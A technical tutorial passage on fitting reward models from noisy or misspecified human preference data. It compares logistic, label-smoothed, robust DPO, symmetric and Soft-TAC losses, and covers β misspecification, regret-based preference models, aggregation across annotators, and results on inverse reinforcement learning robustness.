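At a flip rate of 10%, flips alone explain the one dissenting answer in pair B, so nothing keeps the gap small. The weights move to the edge of the majority wedge, where care counts twice as much as time saved. We can't determine from one answer out of ten whether the second or third row is right.

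Label smoothing is a simpler method, which Mitchell adapted to DPO in 2023. It treats each recorded answer as correct with probability 1 − ε and averages the losses for the two possibilities. Write L(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)) for the logistic loss. Since L(−z) = L(z) + z, the smoothed loss is

(1 − ε) L(z) + ε L(−z) = L(z) + εz.

The extra term penalises large gaps. At ε = 5%, a unanimous pair gets a gap of 2.94 instead of an infinite one, which helps stop the weights growing without limit, as they did in the previous section. But smoothing worsens the error caused by flips. The flips have already pulled the observed rates of 80% and 90% closer to one half than the person's real preferences, and smoothing lowers the fitted gaps further, to 1.21 and 1.82.

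Robust DPO subtracts the flips instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

[(1 − ε) L(z) − ε L(−z)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(z) − εz / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the logistic loss on the clean answer, so with unlimited data and the right ε, it produces the same fit as clean answers would. For the twenty answers at 5%, it gives the same gaps as the mixture. On a unanimous pair, however, the loss falls without limit as the gap grows, whereas the logistic loss never goes below zero. If each pair has only one answer, a flexible model can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the gaps larger.

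Both methods need a flip rate, and published estimates differ. The *Guide* suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real annotation, while *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40%. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an error-detection tool over five public data sets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The tool finds labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so a high figure may mean that people really disagree, or that the model predicts their choices badly. Using 47.8% as the flip rate in the robust loss would therefore be a mistake.

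### Losses that don't need the flip rate

A loss is symmetric if

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for every gap z, where K is a constant. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) credits the main results about such losses to Ghosh and co-workers, who published them in 2015 and 2017. The proof that they tolerate uniform flips takes one line. A clean answer with gap z keeps its loss ℓ(z) with probability 1 − ε and gets ℓ(−z) with probability ε, so its expected loss is

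(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε [K − ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(z) + εK.

If ε is below one half, this is the clean loss times a positive number, plus a constant. The same holds for the sum over all pairs, so minimising the noisy loss gives the same reward functions as minimising the clean loss, and doesn't require knowing the value of ε.

The zero-one loss is symmetric except at a gap of exactly zero. Common symmetric substitutes are the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), and the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat elsewhere. The logistic, hinge, squared and exponential losses are not symmetric.

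None of the useful symmetric losses is convex. If ℓ is convex, then ℓ(−z) is convex too, but symmetry makes ℓ(−z) equal to K − ℓ(z), which is concave. Only a straight line is both convex and concave. The straight line 1 − z is called the unhinged loss, and it is the rule that gave the twenty answers weights proportional to (4, 10) and ranked pair A the wrong way round. That failure is compatible with the proof, because tolerance to flips only means that flips make the loss perform no worse, and the unhinged loss can misrank pairs even on clean answers.

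The shape of a loss also determines which answers influence training most. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares several DPO losses by how strongly each one pushes to widen an answer's gap. The table adds the sigmoid loss to this comparison and uses ε = 10% for the losses that need it. At a gap of −4.6, the current reward gives the recorded answer a probability of 1%.

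| Loss | Push at z = −4.6 | At z = 0 | At z = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Robust DPO | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Fixed-error mixture | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Robust DPO reacts even more strongly than the logistic loss to an answer that contradicts the reward, because it relies on averages over many answers to cancel the flips. The mixture and the sigmoid loss practically ignore such an answer, which is sensible when the answer is wrong but a serious weakness when the answer is right and the reward is wrong. At a gap of −10, the gradient of the sigmoid loss has a size of only about 0.00005, so a fit that starts badly may hardly change.

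### Flips that favour one side

Real errors may lean in one direction. Nishimori and colleagues allow one flip rate, ε₊, when the first option is really better and another, ε₋, when the second is. They argue that this reduces to uniform flips. Swapping the two options in the data reverses the label and the sign of the reward gap, so it leaves every loss unchanged. If an analyst swaps a random half of the pairs, the first option is better half the time, and the overall flip rate becomes

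π ε₊ + (1 − π) ε₋,

where π is the share of pairs whose first option was better to begin with. They conclude that a symmetric loss tolerates asymmetric flips as well.

The reduction is exact if the order of presentation was random from the start, since every pair then has the same chance of either rate. Otherwise it can fail, because the formula gives the average flip rate over all pairs, but the one-line proof requires the same rate on each pair. Suppose the first response always comes from a newer model, whose responses are always longer by the same amount. The older model's response is better in 60% of pairs. Judges make no errors when the newer response is better, and err 40% of the time when the older one is. They therefore choose the newer response in 40% + 24% = 64% of pairs. A reward that can depend only on length will then favour long responses under any sensible loss, although it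 would have favoured short ones if the judges had made no errors. The formula gives an average flip rate of 24%, and if every pair had been flipped at that rate, judges would still have chosen the older model's response in 55% of pairs.

This matters because the paper's own motivating example is an annotator who prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. Shuffling the order of the responses doesn't remove that bias, which depends on their content.

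Their method, SymPO, applies a symmetric loss instead of the logistic one to DPO's implicit reward gap ηh. Before applying it to language models, they tested the losses on the handwritten digits described earlier, with more of the answers flipped at random. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the network identified the larger digit.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
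|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The ramp and sigmoid losses did best in every case, so non-convexity evidently did no harm here. But the proof about minimisers doesn't explain the result, because it assumes unlimited data. With unlimited data, a logistic fit would also put the ten digits in the right order, since each digit would still win more often than every smaller one. The networks trained on 10,000 pairs for a hundred rounds, which is enough to memorise individual mistakes. The bounded losses probably did better because answers that didn't fit had little influence on training, which would also explain their lead even without added flips.

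Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 comparisons from each of two data sets, and GPT-4o-mini judged its responses against reference responses. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate fell from 60.3% with no added flips to 55.5% with 40% of the comparisons flipped, while the sigmoid version's fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO's fell from 84.5% to 79.6% and the sigmoid version's from 85.8% to 82.1%. The loss from *ROPO*, which blends the logistic and sigmoid losses, was best or statistically tied for best in four of the eight settings.

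Robust DPO did no better than plain DPO on UltraFeedback, even though it was given the true flip rate. It scored 55.2% with 40% of answers flipped. I would not rely on this comparison.

In the paper's appendix, the second term of the robust loss has the wrong sign, which would make the loss a rescaled form of label smoothing. If the code has the same error, the experiment did not test robust DPO.

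### Soft-TAC

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, reach nearly the same loss by starting from the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC), a score for how well a reward function matches a person's comparisons. Without ties, the TAC is Manski's maximum score (agreements minus disagreements) divided by the number of answers. Every direction inside the majority wedge has a TAC of 14/20 = 0.7.

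The TAC score is useful by itself. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights by hand for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and six of them saw the score for each attempt. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others' policies.

TAC jumps whenever a gap changes sign, so gradient descent can't maximise it. Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a smooth curve, and the loss for one answer is

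1 − tanh(αz) = 2 / (1 + e^(2αz)),

where α sets how steep the curve is. With α = ½ this is exactly twice the sigmoid loss. It is symmetric, with K = 2.

Theorem 1 assumes that the answers are clean and that at least one available reward function satisfies all of them. As α goes to infinity, the minimisers of the loss are exactly the reward functions that satisfy every answer. This is the constraint model's feasible set with strict inequalities, which exclude the zero reward.

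The theorem depends on the limit. In the earlier case of 10 answers to pair A and 90 to pair B, all for the first trip, with the length of the weight vector capped at 1, Soft-TAC with α = ½ puts the weights at about 110°, compared with 83.9° for the logistic fit. This contradicts all ten answers to pair A and gives time saved a negative weight. Soft-TAC satisfies all 100 answers only once α exceeds about 1.2, but raising α makes the curve steeper, which weakens the gradients away from zero.

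Theorem 2 allows flips whose rate differs from pair to pair, as long as every rate is below one half. If pair i has flip rate εᵢ, its expected loss is

(1 − 2εᵢ) ℓ(zᵢ) + 2εᵢ.

The flips now give the pairs unequal weights, but all the weights are positive, so a reward function that brings every clean loss to zero still minimises the total, again in the limit of large α. The same holds for Boltzmann errors, which are flips that become rarer as the gap in reward grows. The person must pick the better option more than half the time, which is the condition Manski used.

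The theorem also requires one reward function that fits every clean answer. The example with the two language models shows why. The theorem allows its flip rates of 0% and 40%, but no reward based on length fits every clean answer, so the unequal weights determine the outcome.

Muslimani and colleagues compared Soft-TAC with the cross-entropy loss in four environments:

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Significant difference? |
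|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | No |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | No (p = 0.055) |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | No |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | Yes |

The learned weights explain the large effect in the racing game. Only the weight on progress along the track was free to vary. Cross-entropy training set it to 0.5 and Soft-TAC training set it to 7.0, compared with the game's default of 1.0. According to Muslimani and colleagues, the fitted reward misclassified some of the comparisons, and under cross-entropy the large gradients from these comparisons cancelled the gradients from the rest. Under Soft-TAC, the misclassified comparisons had little influence on the fit.

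The labels in this experiment, however, came from recorded lap times, with the faster lap always preferred, so none were flipped at random. The difficult comparisons were ones that the available features couldn't explain. The experiment is therefore evidence that a bounded loss helps when the reward model is too simple, but it provides little evidence about careless judges.

### What order alone is worth

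The price of a symmetric loss is the cardinal information in the answers. For the twenty answers, the total sigmoid loss is

17 − 6σ(a) − 8σ(b),

where a and b are the gaps in pairs A and B. It approaches 3 as both gaps grow, in any direction inside the majority wedge. The 8-to-2 and 9-to-1 splits leave no trace except when a cap or early stopping keeps the weights finite. Under DPO, only unanimous preferences send the gap to infinity. Under the sigmoid version of SymPO, a 51% majority is enough, and the optimal policy never produces the other response.

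Nishimori and colleagues argue that recovering the order of rewards is sufficient, because the commonly used symmetric losses are calibrated and so the guarantee of improvement described earlier applies to them. But that guarantee compares the new policy only with the starting one, not with the best one.

Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, the starting model produces each a third of the time, and the penalty for moving away from it has strength 1. The starting model's average true reward is 3.67. A fitted reward of (0, 0.1, 0.2) puts the responses in the right order, but training on it raises that average only to 4.00. Training on the true reward would have raised it to almost 10.

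Gaps that are too large cause a different problem, which is the more likely of the two when the loss rewards ever larger gaps. Suppose the true rewards are (0, 0.1, 0.2) and the fitted ones are (0, 1, 10). The policy now produces the third response almost every time, and the average true reward rises from 0.1 to 0.2, as the theorem guarantees. But the developer wanted to maximize reward minus the penalty, and training lowers that from 0.10 to −0.90.

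If the penalty is small and each prompt has one clearly best response, these objections matter much less, because any reward that ranks the responses correctly leads to that response. They matter again when outcomes depend on chance, because the size of the difference between rewards can decide whether a gamble is worth taking.

### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover flip rates that vary from pair to pair, even though judges probably confuse similar responses more often than different ones. If each pair can have its own unknown flip rate, the choices alone don't determine either the rate or the gap. An 80% majority could come from a gap of 1.39 with no flips, from a larger gap with some flips, or from a preference for the other option with a flip rate above one half. Any method therefore needs an extra assumption or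 extra data.

Xu and colleagues assume that the flip rate depends on measurable features of the pair. Their method uses the fixed-error mixture, but a logistic regression predicts ε for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their wording is and the current reward gap. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model. They tested the method with a one-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, reversing up to 40% of the answers. At 40%, DPO ranked 51.9% of clean test pairs correctly, robust DPO 47.7% and the new method 70.8%. Without added flips, the new method ranked 73.1% correctly.

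In this test, a simulated noise model scored each pair by its features, and the researchers reversed every pair whose score passed a threshold, so the flips were far from random. The affected pairs were wrong every time, which no symmetric loss can tolerate, and a regression on similar features could learn the pattern. Random flips do less damage, as DPO's drop of only about five points in the SymPO experiments suggests. The test shows how much a good model of the errors can recover under favorable conditions.

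The 2026 paper by Pan and colleagues drops suspicious labels instead of modelling them. It compares each labelled response with the reward model's predictions for responses of similar meaning, and excludes a fixed fraction of the data, the worst matches, from the loss. Somebody has to choose that fraction, and the method can discard an unusual but sincere judgement as an error.

A follow-up paper, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses a small set of trusted labels. People label single responses as good or bad, so each response has two flip rates, the chance that it is marked bad if it is good and the chance that it is marked good if it is bad. A small network estimates both rates. It learns by correcting the noisy labels and comparing the result with trusted labels on similar responses. A version of the robust loss then uses the estimated rates to make a separate correction for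 each response.

The researchers reserved 5% of the clean labels and corrupted the rest at rates that varied by response. The table gives R² on clean test data. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

| Data set | No correction | One rate for all responses | A rate for each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
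| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.803 |

Letting the rate vary produced most of the gain on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a little under half of it on HelpSteer. On HelpSteer, a single global rate did worse than the earlier method of dropping suspicious labels, which scored 0.286 without any trusted labels.

The simulated flip rates came from another reward model's predictions, so a network may learn them more easily than it would learn real annotators' errors. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to pairs for future work. They suggest getting trusted labels from expert audits or repeated annotation, but an expert's labels are clean only if the expert applies the same standard as the annotators they correct.

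## When people fit neither model

Fitting a choice model produces a reward function even when people don't choose the way the model assumes. The simplest mistake is to assume the wrong value of β.

### The wrong β

A wrong β matters when something else fixes the scale of the weights. Suppose again that the hospital's weights must have length 1, which makes the best-fitting β 2.54. Suppose also that all directions are equally probable before any answers arrive. The table shows the posterior for β values of 0.254, 2.54 and 25.4.

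| Assumed β | Most probable direction | Approximate standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.254 | 57° | 36° |
| 2.54 | 49.3° | 6.7° |
| 25.4 | 61.4° | 1.0° |

Both wrong values of β move the most probable direction towards care. The low value leaves 49.3° well within the plausible range, but the high one makes it about 150,000 times less probable than 61.4°. With a β of 25.4, mistakes are almost impossible unless the reward gap is tiny, so fitting the two minority answers to pair A requires shrinking that pair's gap nearly to zero. As β grows further, the most probable direction tends to 63.4° and the standard deviation to zero. The constraint model sets β to infinity, which is the most extreme overestimate.

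*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found the same asymmetry in simulations. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops in small grid worlds, and the algorithm either assumed a β of 1, knew the true β or estimated it. To estimate it, the algorithm first collected answers about four reward functions that it already knew. The estimate worked about as well as the true value. Assuming a β of 1 seriously harmed reward learning when people were noisier than that, and did much less harm when they were more reliable.

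This is partly because a mistaken choice counts more heavily against the true reward as β rises. If the true reward gap is 2, the model assigns the worse option a 12% chance of being chosen at β = 1 and about a two-in-a-billion chance at β = 10.

A low β is not always safe, even with a person who never errs. Ghosal and colleagues argue that it is safe in this case because the true reward maximises the likelihood for any β, but their proof does not account for the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward. In the earlier example with 10 unanimous answers to pair A and 90 to pair B, the best fit with weights of length 1 and β = 1 contradicted every answer to pair A. Underestimating β is usually the safer mistake, but it can still give the wrong ranking when some questions appear much more often than others.

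A well-chosen β can also compensate for some errors that don't fit the Boltzmann model. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who planned short-sightedly, who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, or who were too optimistic about chance events. Estimating β improved the inferred rewards in the first two cases but not in the third. For optimists, the best β varied from one reward function to another, so a value estimated on known rewards didn't carry over to the unknown one. An algorithm given the exact bias often did far better than one that only adjusted β.

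Using a separate β for each kind of feedback matters most when the algorithm chooses what to ask. A person giving a demonstration has a huge set of options, and a careless person will often pick one that reveals little about the reward. A comparison can restrict the choice to two informative trajectories. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β, even when the person was equally reliable at both. An algorithm with the wrong βs therefore chooses less informative questions and also misinterprets the answers.

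The researchers tested this on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. For each reward function, they estimated β from the person's feedback on the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the algorithm could choose between the two types of feedback.

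The study included only seven people, too few to estimate how large the benefit usually is, and the researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The method also requires people to give feedback as if they had someone else's reward function.

### Judging the decision instead of the reward

Adjusting β can't help much if people are judging something other than reward. Researchers usually assume that people comparing short clips of behaviour judge each clip by its total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they instead compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions.

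Let V\*(s) be the best expected return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the best expected return after taking action a there. For a clip with rewards rₜ, define

G = Σ rₜ (summed reward)

D = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)] (regret).

Each term of D is the return that one action gives up. The two choice models are

Summed reward: P(first clip) = σ(G₁ − G₂)

Regret: P(first clip) = σ(D₂ − D₁).

If nothing in the environment is random, the regret simplifies to

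D = V\*(start) − [G + V\*(end)],

so it also takes into account where the clip begins and ends.

Suppose the hospital robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a ward. Two clips start five steps from the ward and last three steps. The robot ends the first clip two steps from the ward and the second eight steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −3, so the usual model predicts that people will split evenly between them. The regrets are 0 and 6, so the regret model predicts that people will pick the first clip 99.8% of the time.

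To find out which model describes people better, the researchers taught online participants a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could compute summed reward and regret for every clip. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out answers was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

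The regret model, which described people's choices better, also produced better rewards from little data. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, it led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 answers or more, both always led to near-optimal behaviour. But the data included a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model's policies did worse than random behaviour.

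Regret also changes what can be learned from error-free answers. Suppose a risky action wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe action gives 0. A person who judges outcomes ranks the win first, then the safe result, then the loss, whether the prize is 11 or 9. A person who judges decisions ranks both risky outcomes above the safe one when the prize is 11, and below it when the prize is 9. The paper proves that unlimited regret-based comparisons determine the optimal policies even if the person never errs. However, the algorithm needs an estimate of the best achievable return for every candidate reward, and the person must be able to recognise good decisions.

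*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The fitted reward for each action is then the negative of its regret. In an environment without randomness, this amounts to potential shaping of the true reward, with V\* as the potential, so it can leave the best policy unchanged. But the fitted reward also depends on the environment, such as the layout of a building. If entering a dead-end corridor was a mistake when the reward was fitted, the fitted reward for entering it stays negative even after builders add a door that turns the corridor into a shortcut.

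### Teaching people to fit the model

Another option is to keep the choice model and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They displayed the regret or summed reward next to each clip, trained people to calculate it, or only reworded the question. They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgements of summed reward, or which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage judgements of regret.

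| Intervention | Target | People (intervention / control) | Significant shift towards target? | Better fitted reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
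| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New wording | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes, small | Yes |
| New wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | No | Yes |

Displaying the quantity is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward function that the algorithm is supposed to infer. Training and rewording are practical. However, the groups were small, and the last column is based on comparing performance curves by eye. In a version of the game with random outcomes, neither of two reworded questions produced a significant shift towards its target.

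Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training interventions led to better reward functions. Their results contradict this for people trained on summed reward in the same game, who followed the assumed model more closely than the control group but whose answers produced worse fitted rewards. The researchers attribute this to limits on what summed-reward comparisons can identify. Training people to match the model is therefore not enough to improve the fitted rewards if their answers then carry less information.

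Regret training didn't carry over to a new game, and the participants reported more difficulty concentrating. They may also have had less room to improve, because untrained people in the new game already fitted the regret model better than trained people fitted the summed-reward model.

All the participants learned the reward function from the experimenters before answering, so the study can't show whether similar training would change a person's own standard. For example, a nurse trained to judge only "immediate outcomes" might stop reporting something she cares about.

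### Many people fitted as one

Most data sets combine answers from many people. Suppose the hospital is choosing between delivery schedules A and B. Among the staff, 60% prefer A by 0.2 and 40% prefer B by 3. If everyone follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the share of answers in favour of A is

0.6 σ(0.2) + 0.4 σ(−3) = 34.9%.

A single Boltzmann fit to the pooled answers gives B a reward 0.62 higher than A's. If nobody makes mistakes, 60% of answers favour A, and the same fit gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's.

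The fitted preference switches because noise makes choices depend on how strongly people prefer an option. People who barely prefer A often pick B by accident, but people who strongly prefer B rarely pick A. If everyone has the same β, A is chosen more often than B only when β exceeds about 8. The effect of intensity levels off, though. If the minority preferred B by 30 instead of 3, A's share of choices would fall only from 34.9% to 33.0%.

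Choices can't separate β from the scale of the reward, so careful annotators gain influence over the pooled fit, just as people with stronger preferences do. Calling B better for the staff as a whole also assumes that one person's 3 is comparable with another's 0.2.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse the general case. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward function, such as who is answering or what mood they are in. As in the earlier example with reworded copies, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate, which they identify with a voting rule called the Borda count. They prove this (Theorem 3.1) for the case where the rewards can be adjusted freely and there are unlimited answers, spread evenly over all pairs.

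The Borda count can reject an option that most people rank first. Suppose there is a third schedule, C, and nobody makes mistakes. The majority ranks the schedules A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the pooled fit now puts B first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count in effect replaces each person's reward for an option with the option's percentile among those available. The minority ranks C between B and A, so including C makes their preference for B over A look stronger, whether or not they feel strongly about it.

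People can also exploit this. If everyone in the majority claims to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

Theorem 3.2 shows that the fitted order matches the order of average rewards if the random disturbances are independent, have the same distribution for every option and meet a mild condition on their shape. A person whose impressions fluctuate as Thurstone described satisfies these conditions, but a population with opposing views generally doesn't.

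No other algorithm can fully solve the problem using comparisons alone. In the errorless case with two schedules, the minority would give the same answers if they preferred B by 0.1 instead of 3. On average, people would then prefer A by 0.08, whereas with a gap of 3 they prefer B by 1.08. Since the data are identical, any algorithm must be wrong in one of the two cases. Theorem 3.4 generalises this result.

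Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the practical effect using a data set with two objectives. Annotators had judged half the comparisons by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but the reward model had no information about which standard applied. The researchers then tested models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness half gave the harmful answer the higher score for 52.4% of these prompts, one trained on the harmlessness half for 3.7%, and one trained on both for 25.1%.

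The proposed remedy is to fit a probability distribution over rewards for each response, so that disagreement shows up as a wide distribution. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% point of its distribution lowered the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions. With this scoring, that version's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The score also penalises a response that most people like and a few merely dislike, so it suits safety better than matters of taste.

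Research on voting axioms, such as work by Procaccia and colleagues and by Nasipuri and colleagues, starts from the properties a combined reward should have. The Borda count violates one such property, that a majority's first choice should win. Axioms make the compromise between people explicit, but they can't recover how strongly people prefer one option to another if the comparisons don't record it.

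### Which errors a fit can survive

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies more generally when a wrong choice model still leads to a usable reward function, in the case of learning from demonstrations. Suppose an algorithm has unlimited data from a demonstrator and finds a reward function that explains the behaviour under its assumed model. The model is robust to an error if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way.

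The Boltzmann model is robust under the weak standard as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often (Theorem 3.1). Under the strong standard, it is robust only to a wrong β (Theorem 3.2). The model that assumes optimal behaviour is not robust to any error under either standard (Theorem 3.3).

Three corridors with true values of 10, 9 and 0 illustrate the difference between the standards. Suppose a demonstrator takes them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. A Boltzmann fit correctly ranks the first corridor highest, but it ranks the worst corridor above the second. A robot that maximizes the fitted reward therefore takes the best corridor when all three are open, but takes the worst one if the first is closed.

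These results are compatible with the damage that Ghosal and colleagues found from a wrong β. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and allow rewards of any size, so rescaling the rewards can make up for the error. Ghosal and colleagues used a handful of answers and a limited set of rewards.

Theorem 3.1 also doesn't carry over to comparisons of trajectories with linear rewards. In every comparison, the hospital colleague with a 10% flip rate picked the better trip more than half the time, yet the logistic fit reversed one of her preferences. The same two weights had to produce all her fitted gaps, whereas under the theorem, the fit can match any pattern of action probabilities.

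Inference is less robust to errors about the demonstrator's planning. Skalse and Abate prove that nearly all natural choice models fail even the weak standard if the algorithm assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 takes a reward of 1 now instead of 3 in two steps, because 3 × 0.25 is 0.75. An algorithm that assumes an optimal person with a factor of 0.9 infers that the later reward is at most 1/0.81, or 1.23. A robot that plans with 0.9 and uses this estimate would take the 1 now, but it should wait, because the later reward is worth 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 at that discount factor.

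This proof requires exact equivalence, and Skalse and Abate expect a small error in the discount factor to do limited damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) later examines how much such errors matter.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches two opposite results about the size of errors in the inferred reward. Theorem 2 shows that with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed and actual behaviour can produce a very large error. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny regions around the actions that happen to be in the data, and real people are unlikely to differ from the assumed model in this way.

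Theorem 3 gives a reassuring bound for better-behaved cases. Let θ be the true reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL,

where KL is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between actual and assumed behaviour, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the parameters change. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a smaller bound on the error.

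The condition that c is positive is strict, and it fails for pair A. The hospital's weights can change along a line that leaves the gap in pair A unchanged. The probability of each answer to pair A then stays the same, so c is zero for that question. The bounds for particular biases can also be loose. For a person who misjudges the environment's transition probabilities, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² times the misjudgement, where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. With four actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, a misjudgement of 0.01 gives a bound of 8, which is very large.

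Their experiments were more encouraging than these bounds. In grid worlds and a simulated lunar landing task, smaller errors in the model of the person went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They also collected landings from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal behaviour to that policy, the reward error fell. But the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the imitation policy stood in for the people. The test shows that the reward error need not become very large, though the setting left little room for that.

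### How far simple models can go

The case for simple models is that a system using them often behaves well even when they describe people badly. In the delivery game, the summed-reward model predicted people's choices less well than the regret model did, but about 180 answers were enough for near-optimal behaviour under either model. Adjusting β recovered some of the loss caused by short-sighted planning without modelling that planning.

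*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives contrary evidence. The paper simulated people with various biases and compared inference under the correct model of each bias with inference under a Boltzmann model with β = 10. Using the wrong model harmed inference much more than the choice of bias did when the algorithm knew the correct model. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead heads for a small nearby reward because the larger one is too far away for them to consider. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice implies that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

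A fixed β of 10 is a strong assumption, so part of the damage may come from overestimating β. Still, adjusting β didn't help with optimists in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations. A simple model is easiest to defend when people mostly choose well, the data are plentiful and the robot will work in the same environment.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that people depart from optimal choice systematically, through framing effects, loss aversion and shortcuts for problems too hard to solve exactly. A list of known biases will always be incomplete, and learning the biases from behaviour faces an identification problem, because the same actions fit a person who pursues a goal and a person who minimises the opposite goal.

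One recommended alternative is a resource-rational model, which treats mistakes as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. Such a model would give less weight to an answer a hospital staff member gave in two seconds than to one she thought about for a minute. It allows fewer explanations of an error than a model that permits arbitrary biases, but it requires assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes her.

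Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to the reward function itself. A sum of rewards for individual steps can't easily represent keeping a promise, unless the state records that somebody made one. They also argue that people can't always weigh one value against another, so sometimes neither of two options is better and the two aren't equally good either, which a single number for each option can't represent.

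The hospital data could reveal such a case. Suppose the staff member picks a fast trip and a careful one equally often, and the fast trip then becomes one unit faster. With the fitted weight of 1.657 on time saved, she should now pick the fast trip 84% of the time. If she still picks it 50% of the time, a Boltzmann fit to these two questions gives time saved a weight of zero, even if she always prefers the faster of two equally careful trips. Changing β or the loss can't fix this, because no weights on these two features produce both patterns.

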